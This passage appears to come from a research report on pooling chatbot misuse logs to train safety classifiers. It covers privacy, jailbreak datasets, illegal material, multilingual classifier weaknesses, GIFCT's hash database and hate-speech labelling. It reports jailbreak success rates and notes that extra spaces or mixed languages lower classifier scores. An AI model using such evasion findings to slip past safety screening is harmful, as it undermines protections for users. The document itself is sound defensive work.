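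The detailed instructions protected people less well than the brief ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve. Differential privacy at its strongest setting made the text useless for analysis. AURA best balanced privacy and usefulness, but the test covered only 53 interviews. A result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and a better model may find clues that today's models miss.

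The last column measures how much a social scientist could still learn about the speakers. A safety classifier needs less of that information. Changing "nurse in a small town" to "health worker" would not usually affect whether a message is a scam, so pooled logs could be rewritten more heavily than archived interviews. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Examples that teach the wrong reader

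Conversations released to train classifiers can also help people cause harm. Anyone can copy a working jailbreak, and a chatbot's harmful reply may contain complete instructions. Lin and colleagues warned that attackers could study their dataset to find messages that evade classifiers trained on it, and that others could use it to train a harmful model.

Training a chatbot on such data is straightforward. Zhao and colleagues trained one on raw WildChat conversations, and it scored slightly above two other open models of the same size. They wanted to show the dataset's value, but someone else could train a model on only the conversations in which a chatbot complied with a harmful request.

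Logs that show which jailbreaks worked are especially useful to attackers. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven popular jailbreaks in WildChat. One got a harmful reply in 16% of cases and another in 71%. The researchers printed one of the prompts in full and offered the others on request to people who could show they needed them for safety research. Withholding these gave limited protection, because many users had copied the prompts from public websites, and anyone with the complete dataset could find them in it.

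A pool can publish counts of each type of abuse with little risk, as well as old jailbreaks that already circulate and no longer work. Ordinary insults are fairly safe to publish after careful rewriting. New jailbreaks, replies with usable instructions and conversations about a crisis need controlled access. Someone has to review regularly which material belongs in each group, since a harmless-looking prompt may work on a newer model.

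Removing the dangerous details might allow wider sharing. A contributor could replace the substances and quantities in a request about poison with placeholders and still leave the request recognisable. It could also remove the chatbot's replies, which usually contain the most dangerous material. ToxicChat provides some evidence that removing replies barely reduces a classifier's performance. Training on the user's message alone gave an F1 score of 72.1, and adding the reply raised it only to 72.6. A classifier that checks replies would still need replies to train on.

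### Material that is unlawful to hold

Controlled access is usually not an option for images of child sexual abuse, because possessing them is a crime in many countries. A developer can acquire such images by accident, as happened with LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to web images, used to train image generators.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected links to abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset. Thiel used software to select likely cases and compared hashes of the images with those of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm about 1,000 of the suspected links. With this arrangement, the Stanford researchers did not have to look at the images.

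The German non-profit that maintained LAION-5B withdrew it and, in August 2024, issued a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The original contained only links, but anyone who had used it to download the images could have received illegal material without knowing. Hash matching cannot detect an image that nobody has catalogued, including one that an AI system has just generated.

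In England and Wales, making or possessing an indecent photograph of a child is an offence. Making includes downloading, and the law also covers realistic computer-generated images. A 2015 law bans possession of written advice on sexually abusing children, with a defence for people who have a legitimate reason. Holding a chatbot's reply could therefore be unlawful even if the log contains no images.

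These laws also made it risky for developers to test whether their models would produce abuse images. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection organisations to run such tests. The government said it would consult experts on keeping the material secure and protecting the testers' wellbeing. The proposal covers model testing, so it would not give companies a general right to exchange abuse images for training.

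American law also makes knowing possession of abuse images a crime, with no general exemption for research. Providers that find such images must report them to NCMEC and preserve the reported material for a year. A pool's operators should therefore screen uploads before they reach the main store, and leave confirmed abuse images to organisations with legal authority to handle them.

### Agreements, hashes and secure rooms

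An access agreement is easy to set up and keeps out people unwilling to give their names. It also gives the publisher grounds to act against someone who breaks the terms, if the publisher discovers the breach. But neither a licence nor a request form lets the publisher see what happens on a downloader's computer, so someone could ask a language model to identify the users in a dataset without the publisher knowing.

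Sharing hashes avoids sharing the messages themselves, but hashes are of little use for catching reworded prompts or training classifiers. An attacker can also recover a short message by hashing likely phrases until one matches, as with the hashed internet addresses.

In a secure room, the data stays on the operator's computers. An approved researcher sends in code, the operator runs it, and staff check the results before releasing them. Nicholas listed such arrangements and differential privacy as ways companies might give researchers access to chat logs, but warned that the protection might not be enough. In a related approach, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyzes Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations that cannot be made public, then repeats the analysis on WildChat so that others can check the method.

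Results can also identify people. Suppose a researcher asks how many flagged users live in a certain town and gets the answer 12, then asks how many of them are not nurses and gets 11. The researcher now knows that one flagged user there is a nurse. An operator can refuse to answer questions about small groups or add noise to the counts. Before releasing a classifier trained in the room, the operator would also have to test whether it is vulnerable to membership inference.

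Researchers have attacked rewritten text and measured how often they succeeded, but they have not publicly tested access agreements or secure rooms for chat logs in a comparable way. A secure room does let its operator record every request and close the account of anyone who misuses the data. It would suit a pool's most dangerous examples, while small providers could receive the finished classifier.

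### Why a release cannot be recalled

WildChat's maintainers removed sensitive conversations from the public version after Mireshghallah and colleagues reported them, but could not remove them from copies that people had already downloaded. The LMSYS-Chat-1M licence allows its maintainers to demand deletion, but they must take users' word that they have complied. Developers had already trained widely used image generators on part of the LAION-5B image dataset when its maintainers withdrew it.

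Li wrote to Anthropic one day after it published the interviews and suggested that it withdraw them and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified this in the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. The Internet Archive saved a copy of the dataset's page within three days of the dataset's release.

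The risk to people in a published dataset can also grow over time. In one of the interviews, a scientist described a project that Li could not match to a publication, probably because the paper was still under review, though Li did find earlier papers by a similar group of authors. Once the new paper appears, anyone with a copy of the interview may be able to identify the scientist.

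## Safety classifiers across languages

Most public data for training safety classifiers is in English, and a pool would probably have the same imbalance, because contributors would collect the most examples where they have the most users. Such a pool could still help protect speakers of other languages, because training on abuse examples in one language helps a classifier detect abuse in others, though much more in some languages than in others. A classifier that performs badly in a language can also add many mislabeled examples in that language to the pool.

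### How examples in one language help in another

Developers usually build a safety classifier from a language model already trained on text in many languages. The model represents each message as a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even in different languages. When engineers train the model on labelled English messages, it learns which combinations of numbers go with the label "unsafe". If the French version of the parcel message gets nearly the same numbers as the English one, the classifier will flag it even though none of the labelled messages were in French. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

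Some developers rely heavily on transfer between languages. The classifier described in *CREST* (2025) covers 100 languages, but its developers trained it on only 13, which they chose to represent groups of similar languages.

Safety classifiers transfer between languages best when the cases are obvious. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports a test of a simple classifier trained only on English prompts, using the internal activations of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The AUC, which measures how well the classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, was 0.99 in Swahili and 0.98 in Amharic when the harmless prompts were easy to recognise. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the AUC fell to 0.79 in Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic, which is little better than guessing. It stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 in languages with plenty of training text.

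A request for a sample scam message for a staff course is difficult to classify because it resembles misuse. A provider that tested its classifier only on obvious abuse and small talk would miss such cases and could wrongly conclude that the classifier worked equally well in every language.

### Where transfer breaks down

A model that has seen little text in a language scores messages in that language less accurately. Machine translation is also worse for such languages, so developers cannot easily make up for the shortage with translated examples.

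**Fragmented words.** Models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a rarer language may be split into several fragments that mean little on their own. In *SEA-Guard*, a study of South-East Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers are sensitive to how text is divided. Inserting extra spaces into harmful messages lowered the scores classifiers gave them.

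**Mixed languages.** Many people switch languages within a sentence. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on harmful prompts in English and on versions that mixed several languages. On the mixed versions, the F1 score of the paper's own classifier fell from 94 to 89 out of 100, and MD Judge's fell from 91 to 50.

**Transliteration.** Speakers of Bangla, Hindi or Arabic often type in Latin letters, with no standard spelling. *BanglaShield* (2026) covers Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. It points out that earlier multilingual studies compared languages but not the written forms of one language. A classifier's good score on Bangla script may therefore not apply to the messages many Bangla speakers send.

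**Slang and coded terms.** A drug dealer's code word may be an ordinary word for a food or a colour. Translating English examples produces the drug's dictionary name, so the code word never appears in the training data. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *IndicGuard* that their classifier for Indian languages may miss fast-changing slang. Recent logs from local users would help, which is a good reason to pool them.

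### PolyGuard: seventeen languages, mostly by translation

PolyGuard covers Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. Kumar and colleagues left out languages with little text because they lacked models that could translate into them well enough.

About three-quarters of the training data, 1.47 million examples, came from machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and replies. Another 430,000 examples came from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The most common harms were non-violent crime and hate in the translated data, and sexual content and sex crimes in the real conversations.

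Each translation kept the label of its English original. To check whether these labels still fit, the researchers had three people judge each of 50 items per language. The judges agreed only moderately about what was harmful, with scores between 0.33 and 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about as low for the English originals as for the translations. The majority label for an original nearly always matched the one for its translation (0.94 on average), though less often in Japanese (0.76). Translation seems to have changed few labels, but the same people judged both versions, which probably made their answers more consistent.

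For testing, Kumar and colleagues translated the separate test portion of WildGuardMix into the same languages, which gave 29,000 examples. On harmful requests, PolyGuard's F1 score was 87, compared with 68 for Meta's Llama Guard 3, the best other model they tested. This test favours PolyGuard because its training data came from the same English collection. Its lead was smaller on a group of outside tests, where it averaged 75 and the best other model averaged 71.

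Kumar and colleagues did not break these results down by language. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) did so in *CultureGuard*, while testing a rival classifier they had built at Nvidia. The table gives F1 scores for prompts on PolyGuard's own test and on RTP-LX, a set of hand-translated toxic prompts.

| Test and classifier | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
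| PolyGuard's test: PolyGuard | 87.5 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| PolyGuard's test: CultureGuard | 83.9 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| PolyGuard's test: Llama Guard 3 | 76.2 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 61.8 |
| RTP-LX: PolyGuard | 91.6 | 89.7 | 82.8 | 80.5 | 89.5 | 76.7 |
| RTP-LX: CultureGuard | 96.2 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 92.5 | 84.0 |
| RTP-LX: Llama Guard 3 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 36.8 |

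PolyGuard and CultureGuard each beat the other on one of the tests. PolyGuard scored 4 points lower in Thai than in English on the machine-translated test, but 15 points lower on the hand-translated one. The tests contain different kinds of prompt, so translation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a classifier trained on machine translations has an advantage on tests with the same awkward phrasing, and users don't write that way.

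Training on multilingual data made PolyGuard perform more evenly across languages than older classifiers. For detecting harmful replies, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists PolyGuard's F1 scores as 77.7 in English and 77.2 in Arabic. WildGuard, trained on the English data that Kumar and colleagues translated, scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic.

### English only, translations or native examples

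Joshi and colleagues provide the best comparison of English-only and translated training data. They translated an English safety dataset into eight languages. For another version, a language model first adapted culturally specific examples by changing names, places, festivals and social groups. For instance, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sikhs in the Indian version. The table shows F1 scores on prompts from their own test.

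| Training data | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English only | 86.3 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| English and translations | 86.6 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| English and culturally adapted translations | 86.8 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 84.8 |

English examples transferred fairly well to Spanish but poorly to Japanese. Translation closed most of the gap. It also helped greatly on the hand-translated RTP-LX prompts, raising the Thai score from 44 to 81. Adaptation added about a point on the researchers' own test, which contains adapted examples, but lowered the Thai score on RTP-LX to 79.

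Training a classifier on a few well-chosen languages provides most of the benefit of training it on many. When Joshi and colleagues trained on English and Hindi, the average F1 score across 17 languages was 79. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84, and adding eight more languages raised it by one more point. Bramhecha and colleagues trained on English and ten Indian languages, mostly with machine-translated text. Their classifier averaged 88 in the ten Indian languages. In six related languages it was not trained on, it scored between 75 (Konkani) and 84 (Nepali).

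The value of native examples, meaning text that people wrote in the language themselves, is harder to measure. In the closest experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained one version of PolyGuard on the translations, one on the real conversations and one on both.

| Training data | PolyGuard's test (F1) | Outside multilingual tests (F1) | Unsafe messages found in other datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
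| 1.47 million translated examples | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| 430,000 examples from real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |

On the outside tests, the classifier trained on real conversations did as well as the one trained on more than three times as many translations. This is encouraging for pooling misuse logs, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of native writing, because the two training sets also differ in subject and in who labelled them. The classifier trained on real conversations did much worse on the translated test, so combining the two sets seems safest.

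For South-East Asia, Tasawong and colleagues avoided translation by having language models write examples directly in English and seven regional languages (Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese). They produced 870,000 examples per language on local subjects such as food, festivals and politics. They then compared classifiers on culturally specific prompts, using a measure from 0 to 100 that summarises precision across all thresholds. On the hardest prompts, PolyGuard scored 54 in English but 41 in the regional languages. The largest version of SEA-Guard scored 60 in English and 62 in the regional languages.

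Tasawong and colleagues conclude that training on translations leaves classifiers weak on local content. PolyGuard's result supports this conclusion, but the largest version of ShieldGemma, a general classifier from Google, scored 59 in both English and the regional languages. The underlying model may matter as much as the source of the training examples.

### Tests with native speakers in 2026

Test data has the same shortage of native text. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), only about 20% of test datasets for the least-resourced languages contain native text, compared with about 40% for the best-resourced.

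*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with about 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Native speakers took part in every stage of building it. A language model wrote scenarios set in the relevant country, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. People from that country checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations.

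Nearly half of the dedicated safety classifiers scored 53 or less out of 100 in the African languages. Half the prompts are safe, so random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the others mostly flagged harmless ones. General-purpose models did better. One with nine billion parameters, adapted to African languages, scored 91. Azime and colleagues also trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on African data and found that it could compete with models up to 30 times larger, so small providers could afford to run a decent classifier.

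Newer and larger models seem much less affected by language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared how models that screen AI agents judged the same material in different languages. The verdicts of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B did not change in any group of languages. A small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, reversed its verdict in 10.8% of cases in Swahili and 11.1% in Amharic. Many providers use small models for screening because they have to check every message cheaply.

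Other recent tests avoid translating English prompts. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write prompts directly in 13 language settings, based on local regulations. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) contains dialogues in ten African languages, based on questions from experts. None of these tests consists of abuse that native speakers sent to a chatbot, which is what a pool would collect.

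### When adding a language makes another worse

A model of fixed size uses the same weights for every language, so adding a language can reduce performance in others. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that correct informal spelling. Performance peaked with two or three languages and was about 40% lower with twelve. Limiting total training data made the drop steeper, and adding data did not prevent it. *Interference Matrix* (2025) found that adding a single badly matched language reduced performance in most of the others.

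Safety classifiers have shown smaller losses. The final version of CultureGuard scored up to 1.5 points lower than the English-only classifier on some English tests and higher on others. Tasawong and colleagues report that adding general safety data to SEA-Guard's training improved its results on general tests but worsened them on local content. A pool's operator should therefore compare the old and new classifiers in every language, including English, after each addition.

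### One threshold, two error rates

Suppose a provider chooses a threshold at which its classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in English. It uses the same threshold in a second language, where the classifier gives harmless messages slightly higher scores and so wrongly flags 4% of them. If 95% of the provider's traffic is in English and the rest is in the second language, the overall false positive rate is 1.15%, and the provider may not notice the higher rate in the second language.

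Suppose also that each language has 1,000 abusive messages, of which the classifier finds 900.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abusive messages flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| All flags | 10,900 | 40,900 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 2.2% |

Abuse is equally common in both languages, but 79% of the flagged messages are in the second. If the provider sends the flagged messages to a pool unchecked, 40,000 harmless messages become training examples of abuse.

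The classifier may then learn to treat the language itself as a sign of abuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this shortcut, in which a non-Latin script alone raises a message's score. A classifier trained on pooled misuse logs would be especially prone to it, because contributors have to add safe messages from elsewhere. If they added 95,000 safe messages in English and 5,000 in the second language, 10% of the English training examples would be labeled unsafe, and 89% of those in the second language. The classifier could then label most of the training data correctly from the language alone.

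Retraining could thus raise the false positive rate in the second language from 4% to, say, 6%. The classifier would then wrongly flag 60,000 of the next million harmless messages in that language, and those flags would go back into the pool.

Human review can break this cycle, but uneven review can make the imbalance worse. Suppose English-speaking reviewers dismiss 95% of the wrong flags in English, while reviewers who rely on machine translation dismiss only 70% of those in the second language. That leaves 500 wrong labels in English and 12,000 in the second language, so the ratio rises from four to one before review to 24 to one after it.

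### Thresholds and tests for each language

The provider can set a separate threshold for each language. In the example, it might raise the threshold in the second language from 0.8 to 0.9, which would bring the false positive rate down to 1% but miss more abuse in that language. If the AUC is 0.56, as it was for the difficult Amharic prompts, no threshold would work well, and the provider should not let the classifier block messages automatically.

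Setting a threshold accurately takes many harmless messages. At a false positive rate of 1%, 500 of them would produce five false alarms on average, but chance could easily make it one or ten. With 5,000 messages, the average is 50 and the usual range is about 36 to 64. AfriGuard's test has roughly 500 safe prompts per language, enough to reveal a serious problem but not to set a threshold. These prompts also share scenarios with unsafe ones, so they probably cause more false alarms than everyday messages would. The provider should set the threshold using a sample of its ordinary traffic instead.

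A provider should also treat mixed-language messages and transliterated text as separate groups, since language-detection software may misidentify their language. Where the provider can't set precise thresholds, a coarser setting may help. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a strict mode that treats controversial messages as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe. A provider could use the loose mode in languages with many false alarms.

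### Keeping large languages from dominating

Sampling can stop English from dominating the training. If language i has nᵢ examples, the operator can set its share of the training data to

nᵢᵃ / Σ nⱼᵃ,

where a is between 0 and 1. Suppose the pool has 90,000 examples in English, 9,000 in Hindi and 1,000 in Yoruba. With a at 1, the shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. With a at 0.5, they are about 70%, 22% and 7%.

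The drawback is that in a training run of 100,000 examples, the classifier would now see each Yoruba message about seven times. Repeating messages makes it easier to infer whose conversations were in the training data, and it gives errors more weight. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that going from 25 to 400 languages hardly affected performance in English when each language kept its natural share, but that oversampling very small languages brought in noisy text and reduced performance.

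A simpler approach is to use fewer English examples. With 20,000 of them, the shares would be 67%, 30% and 3%, and no examples would be repeated. The operator would still need to limit each contributor's share within each language.

### What native speakers can catch

Native speakers can find errors that automatic checks miss. Tasawong and colleagues had 32 of them each review 100 examples from SEA-Guard's training data. About 8% of the examples were both poorly written and poorly labeled. Most of these were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched into Thai or English.

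In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts in ten languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were to handle safely in one language than in another. But native speakers found severe mistranslations among the most extreme cases. A pool's operator could therefore have native speakers first review the messages on which the classifier behaves most differently in two languages.

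Software can help check translations and labels where reviewers are scarce. Joshi and colleagues translated their examples back into English and kept only those whose safety label stayed the same. This removes many bad translations, but it also discards good ones when the translation back into English is wrong, and it cannot show whether the original label was right. *BabelSafe* used five language models to label its prompts and kept only those on which at least four agreed. Native speakers agreed with these labels 82% of the time. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that automated judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

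Even a small review would expose the error in the threshold example. A native speaker who read 200 of the 40,900 flags, chosen at random, would find only about four abusive messages. The operator could then reject the batch before anyone trained on it. Finding smaller errors would require larger samples. Speakers of the same language in different countries may also disagree about what counts as harmful.

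## Terrorist content and hate speech: labels that differ between countries

Countries disagree about what counts as terrorism or hatred, and native speakers can't settle that disagreement the way they can correct a bad translation. A pool that serves many countries has to impose one definition or find a way to accommodate several. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit led by technology companies, has tried to work with a single definition.

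Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when the Islamic State was using their services for propaganda. It became an independent organisation in 2020 and had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Anthropic joined in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). GIFCT's shared database contains hashes of images, videos and documents, not chatbot conversations. It is still a useful example for pooling misuse logs because its members had to agree on what to include.

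### How a member adds and matches a hash

Suppose a video platform finds a propaganda image. Its staff remove the image under the platform's own rules, check that it fits GIFCT's categories, compute a hash and upload it with a label. The image and the user's data stay with the platform.

Most hashes of the kind described earlier match only exact copies. GIFCT also uses perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look similar. GIFCT (2021) explains the main method, PDQ, in a report on widening the database's categories. It converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size and turns its pattern of light and dark into a hash of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, PDQ counts the positions where their hashes differ.

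If the digits were random, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 positions. A copy with a small logo added might differ in 12, so a member that accepts up to 30 differences would find it. A higher limit would match copies that had been altered more heavily, but it would also match more unrelated pictures.

When a member finds a match, it decides what to do under its own rules. It can also record whether it agrees with the label, and other members can see this feedback. A perceptual hash covers only the picture, not its context, so a news report that shows a frame from a propaganda video can match as well as the propaganda itself.

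### From a sanctions list to types of behaviour

Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so the founding companies limited the database to material from groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list, which in practice meant mainly al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State. Companies could apply this rule without judging each group, and no government could add a group to the list on its own.

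The rule excluded the manifestos of far-right attackers who did not belong to a listed group, such as Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 cited Breivik, and the man who attacked a supermarket in El Paso, Texas, later that year cited the Christchurch manifesto. After Christchurch, GIFCT made an exception for footage that attackers produce themselves. Members could then share hashes of the Christchurch video, but still not of the manifesto.

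GIFCT widened the categories again after its 2021 report. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), an item qualifies if it comes from a group on the UN list, if an attacker or accomplice made it and the attack triggered GIFCT's emergency procedure, or if it fits a behavioural category. The behavioural categories include attackers' manifestos and terrorist groups' branded publications.

At the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT (2025). About 330,000 were images, 78,000 were videos and only 200 were documents, so admitting manifestos had added very few items. The table shows how the labels for types of behaviour were distributed. The 2021 figures leave out material from specific attacks, and the labels then applied only to groups on the UN list.

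| Type of behaviour | July 2021 | End of 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Glorifying terrorist acts | 83% | 76% |
| Graphic violence | 15% | 17% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 2% | 5% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 0.1% | 2% |

So most of the database depends on the category that leaves the most room for judgement. Two reviewers will usually agree that a video shows a killing, but may well disagree about whether a song about a dead fighter glorifies terrorism or mourns a relative.

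The number of hashes is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. About 13% of the hashes had a label for a specific attack. Of those, 40% (roughly 120,000) concerned one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, presumably because people circulated many altered copies of the same footage.

### What critics object to

The oldest complaint about GIFCT's database is that it is ideologically biased. BSR, the consultancy that later reviewed Lantern, assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights in 2021. Many of the people it consulted thought the database reflected a wider bias in counter-terrorism, with too much attention to Islamist extremism and too little to white supremacism. GIFCT accepted much of this criticism and says on its page about the database that it widened the categories partly to address the bias. Its 2024 figures do not include the number of items from groups on the UN list, so readers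 cannot tell how far the balance has shifted.

Outsiders also cannot check what the database contains, because only members have access to it and nobody can turn a hash back into the picture. GIFCT could let journalists submit a picture and learn whether it matches, but propagandists could use the same service to find out which edits escape detection. Giving a few independent researchers access to the original items would avoid this, though the companies, not GIFCT, hold the originals.

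A mistaken hash can reach many companies. At the end of 2024, two dozen services and companies had connected to the database or were connecting to it. Only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback from other members. In nearly all of that feedback, members agreed with the label, but they presumably comment on items they match, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%. Companies also delete removed content after a time to comply with privacy law. If the hash stays in the database after that, the uploader can no longer check it against the original.

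Some of the removed material may be evidence, such as an execution video that the killers post as propaganda and a human rights group posts as proof of a war crime. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises a discussion among technology companies and rights experts, warns that removed content may be impossible to recover. Participants expected wrongful removals to fall most heavily on marginalised groups, as BSR did for Lantern, and they counted Muslims among those groups. One participant still thought that not using hash databases would probably harm human rights more than using them.

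### GIFCT's replies and the changes since 2024

GIFCT mainly replies that a hash match never removes content by itself, because each member applies its own rules. As in Lantern, these separate rules protect users only if staff review the matches.

The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* criticizes the same rule as too lax. The campaign group finds it disturbing that companies don't have to remove matched items or tell anyone about them. GIFCT could address this criticism by making removal compulsory, but then one company's mistake would take an item down everywhere.

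In response to criticism of its secrecy, GIFCT points to its annual reports. GIFCT (2022) also announced the results of its first quality review of a sample of hashes. BSR has presented GIFCT as an example for Lantern to follow. It believes GIFCT helped to win its critics' trust by consulting them, making a video explaining the database and publishing detailed reports. BSR has worked for GIFCT, so it is not a neutral judge.

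In 2024, GIFCT convened a working group to review what belongs in the database. Researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led the group and consulted member companies and six government and civil society organisations. The group recommended changes to make the database more transparent and accurate, and examined why so few members give feedback. GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out the recommendations during 2025.

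The clearest result so far is Compass, a website where members can find background on extremist groups and attacks. Gilmour (2026) writes in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* that the site draws on the group's findings. Better background should help a reviewer who doesn't recognise a flag or slogan, but an error rate for the labels would still be needed to show whether accuracy had improved.

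GIFCT is also preparing to share more than hashes. *GIFCT's 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) reports that GIFCT has a new confidentiality agreement for this purpose and that a 2026 group is studying audio, web addresses and the routes users take between platforms. The Global Network Initiative had warned that moving from hashes to usernames and similar signals increases the risk of misidentifying people.

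### The same posts and memes in five countries

Hate speech is a broader subject than the narrow one GIFCT's members share, and two studies have measured how much countries disagree about it. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of English social media posts called CREHate. They took 980 posts from an older dataset that mainly reflects North America and collected 150 more from each of four other countries. Five people in each country read the same United Nations definition and labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority view became that country's label.

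*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) used a similar method for memes. Native speakers checked and corrected machine translations of the captions so that people in each country could judge the same meme in their own language.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes in five languages |
| Countries | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, UK, US | China, Germany, India, Mexico, US |
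| Labellers | 1,061 | 445 |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Four of the five agree | 25.5% | 30% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Closest pair | Australia and UK, 83.7% | US and Germany, 78% |
| Most distant pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | US and India, 67% |

Some of the disagreement arises because labellers don't know the local references or slurs. CREHate includes a racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black district of New York. Labellers in four countries found it hateful, but those in South Africa did not. Australian labellers did not object to a post with a British slur for Travellers, although those in the other four countries did. But Lee and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different readings of sarcasm and to labellers' own opinions on divisive topics.

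Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why the two countries' labels for particular memes differed. More than half of the explanations concerned sensitivity about minorities or social norms, 31% concerned history, politics, or stereotypes specific to one country, and 5% concerned language errors. One meme was a joke about arriving in Cologne in time for New Year. Only the Germans, who remembered the mass sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015, labelled it hateful.

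Agreement also varied by subject. On average, two countries gave the same label to 78% of memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on 42% of the memes about transgender people, but that figure covers one of 15 topics and rests on a small number of memes.

### How much of the disagreement is national

Small panels disagree with each other even when all their members come from the same country. Suppose 60% of a country's people find a post hateful. A panel of five will label it hateful by majority vote 68% of the time, so two panels from that country will give the same label only 57% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²).

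Both studies allowed for this by comparing countries with randomly mixed panels. In Multi3Hate, pairs of mixed panels agreed on 79% of the memes on average, while pairs of countries agreed on 74%. This gap is modest, though larger than chance would explain. It is substantial for the United States and India, which agreed on only 67%. Three pairs of countries, including the United States and Germany, agreed about as often as mixed panels did.

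Country is also only a rough proxy for culture. In CREHate, labels differed significantly by race, gender and education as well as nationality. A pool with one label per country, instead of one global label, would still hide minority views within each country.

### From social media to chatbots

A pool of misuse logs would contain requests and replies. People in the PolyGuard study had trouble agreeing on how to label these even within one language, and national differences would probably increase the disagreement. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an offensive joke may want to understand it or reuse it, so reviewers can disagree about the user's purpose as well as the joke.

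Using AI models as labellers would not make the pool neutral. Bui and colleagues tested five models on their memes, and the models' labels matched the American ones best in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and form of input. The best model matched 76% of American labels but only 63% of Indian ones. Prompting the models in the country's own language made little difference. The models were from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a pool's operator should test whether a model favours one country's labels before adding its labels to those made by people.

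### When one country supplies most of the labels

Suppose three countries contribute 80, 10 and 10 labels for the same post, and only the two smaller ones find it hateful.

| Country | Labels | "Hateful" | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| C | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 23% |

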